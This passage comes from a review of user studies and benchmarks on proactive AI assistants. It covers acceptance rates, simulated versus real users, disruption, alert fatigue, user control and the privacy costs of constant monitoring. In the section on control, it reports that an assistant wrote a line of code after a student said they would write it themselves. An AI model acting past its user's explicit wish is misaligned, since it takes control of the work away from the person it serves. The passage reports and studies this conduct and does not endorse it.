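| After the developer gave the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

A commit marks the end of a piece of work, when many developers are ready to review it. Someone who has just rejected the AI's edit has less reason to want more suggestions from it, and one developer compared offers made at that point to advertising.

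Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code the assistant suggested unprompted, compared with 101 seconds when they started the conversation themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to take in. However, the developers' own questions may have been harder, and some of the unprompted suggestions may have needed little thought. Two thirds of participants said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% found its chat suggestions reliable.

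Before the trial, seven other developers tested an early version that opened the chat panel automatically. They found this intrusive and wanted to be asked first. ProAgent's users, by contrast, had not wanted to be asked, probably because its help was less disruptive. A train time shown on a pair of glasses takes a second to read, while an unexpected chat panel takes over part of the workspace. It makes sense for an assistant to ask before doing something disruptive, but not before showing a short fact.

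### Comparing simulated and human acceptance

The three trials that counted individual offers in live use give broadly similar rates.

| | People | Offers | Rate of offers | Taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | 1,100 | About 58 an hour of writing | 42% |
| *Assistance or Disruption?* | 18 | 398 | About 40 an hour of programming | 53% |
| Kuo and colleagues | 15 | 229 | Three or four per active user a day | 48% |

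With GPT-5-mini as the user, most assistants in PARE-Bench had acceptance rates of 58% to 78%. These rates are not directly comparable with how often real writers open suggestions, so the difference of about 20 points does not show that simulated users are too generous by that much. Accepting a proposal in PARE-Bench authorises a whole task, which is a bigger step than opening a writing suggestion, which commits the writer to nothing. People also ignore many offers without reading them, whereas a simulated user has the full proposal in its prompt.

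None of these studies tested the same assistant in the same scenarios with both simulated and real users. Until one does, simulations are most useful for finding failures that don't depend on user preferences, such as offering to do a task the assistant can't complete. They are much less reliable for estimating how many offers people will accept.

### What unwanted help does to people

Loss of concentration is the best-documented drawback of proactive help, at least as people experience it. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, students rated the purely reactive assistant at 1.6 out of 7 for disruption, the proactive one at 4.6 and the proactive one with a visible cursor at 3.8. The last two ratings did not differ reliably. Disruptions were most common while students were writing code they had already planned, and rare while they were debugging. But students finished tasks in about the same time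 with all three assistants. Laboratory studies of interruption similarly found clearer effects on annoyance than on speed.

A count of ignored offers doesn't prove alert fatigue, in which earlier unhelpful alerts make people ignore later useful ones. To show fatigue, a study has to follow the same people's responses over time. Kuo and colleagues report that developers opened offers at a stable rate over the five days. That seems to be evidence against fatigue, but the number of active users fell from 18 to 8 over the same period, and those who stopped may have been the most annoyed.

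A steady average could hide fatigue if the less responsive developers drop out. Suppose ten developers open 30% of offers and another eight open 60%, for an average of 43%. If the ten leave and the other eight start opening only 43%, the average stays the same even though everyone who stayed has become less responsive. The developers who actually left may also just have been busy, and three or four offers a day is a weak test of fatigue in any case.

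These trials provide even less evidence about how many people would turn an assistant off. In *Need Help?*, students could not switch off the proactive suggestions, because the experiment was about how people used them, but several asked for a way to do so. One way to keep users from wanting to turn an assistant off is to learn from their reactions. For example, when a ProAgent user says that they don't care about the buses at a particular stop, the system stops mentioning them there. In tests on the recordings, such feedback reduced false detections by 5.8%.

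The evidence is mixed on whether proactive assistants reduce users' control. Students in *Assistance or Disruption?* rated their awareness of what the assistant was doing at 4.2 out of 7 when it acted on its own without a visible cursor, compared with 6.6 for the reactive version. One student told the assistant that they would write a line themselves, and it wrote the line anyway. But ratings of control did not differ significantly between the versions, and some students said they could still steer the work. With 18 students, the study could have missed a moderate loss of control.

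While using the assistant, half of these students came to depend on it to write the code and became observers or reviewers. One reported paying less attention to what it wrote. Some welcomed the change because it left them more time for design. None of this shows that the students lost any skill, or that they would have relied less on an assistant that waited for requests.

The writers feared something similar. One avoided the button that let a partner write text because people would end up always clicking it and limit their own creativity. Only 19% of offers led to AI-written text that the writer kept. None of these studies tested what people could do afterwards without the assistant, and INT-BENCH's results on learning come from a simulated student. The feared lasting harm to skills therefore remains unproven.

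### The privacy cost of watching

An assistant that rarely intervenes may still have to monitor the user all the time. In the writing study, the editor sent the language model the current text, the writer's goal, the cursor position and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes at each possible opportunity to intervene, even if no partner then appeared. Zhang and colleagues warn that such data can reveal private content, and that a person's typing habits may help identify them.

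The researchers told participants not to enter personal details, confidential work or other highly sensitive information. They acknowledge that this puts the responsibility on the user and may be unrealistic in everyday writing. The instruction also probably kept participants' most important work out of the study, so the high ratings may not apply to such work.

They recommend that future systems tell users clearly what the software monitors, store data only briefly, and let users pause monitoring and delete collected data. They also recommend asking for separate consent before using the data to train models. Kuo and colleagues collected anonymous usage statistics with the developers' consent, but no source code or file names. ProAgentBench's volunteers could blur or delete screenshots before handing them over.

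These protections are all for the user, but the data also includes other people, who usually have no say. ProAgent's participants recorded video and sound in restaurants, museums and subway stations. Yang and colleagues suggest using lights or sounds to alert bystanders when the device is recording. Bystanders could then move away, but the alert wouldn't let them refuse or have the recording deleted.

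A warning light doesn't help people whose messages appear on the user's screen. Someone planning a flight to Lisbon may have agreed to let an assistant read the chat, but Ana, who wrote the message about the 12th, has not agreed and has no way of knowing. PARE-Bench gives the assistant a record of actions instead of screenshots, a design its paper describes as a natural privacy boundary. But the assistant still receives the full text of incoming emails, sometimes before the user has read them.

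Running the model on the user's own device would at least keep this material away from outside companies, and both *Proactive Agent Research Environment* and Yang and colleagues favour it. But in PARE-Bench, the best of the small models suited to this met 18.5% of the user's goals, compared with 42% for the best large models. As a compromise, the benchmark's paper suggests having a small model on the phone monitor activity and a larger one in the cloud take over only after the user accepts a proposal. The paper did not test this arrangement, and accepting a proposal could still send other people's messages to the cloud along with the user's own.
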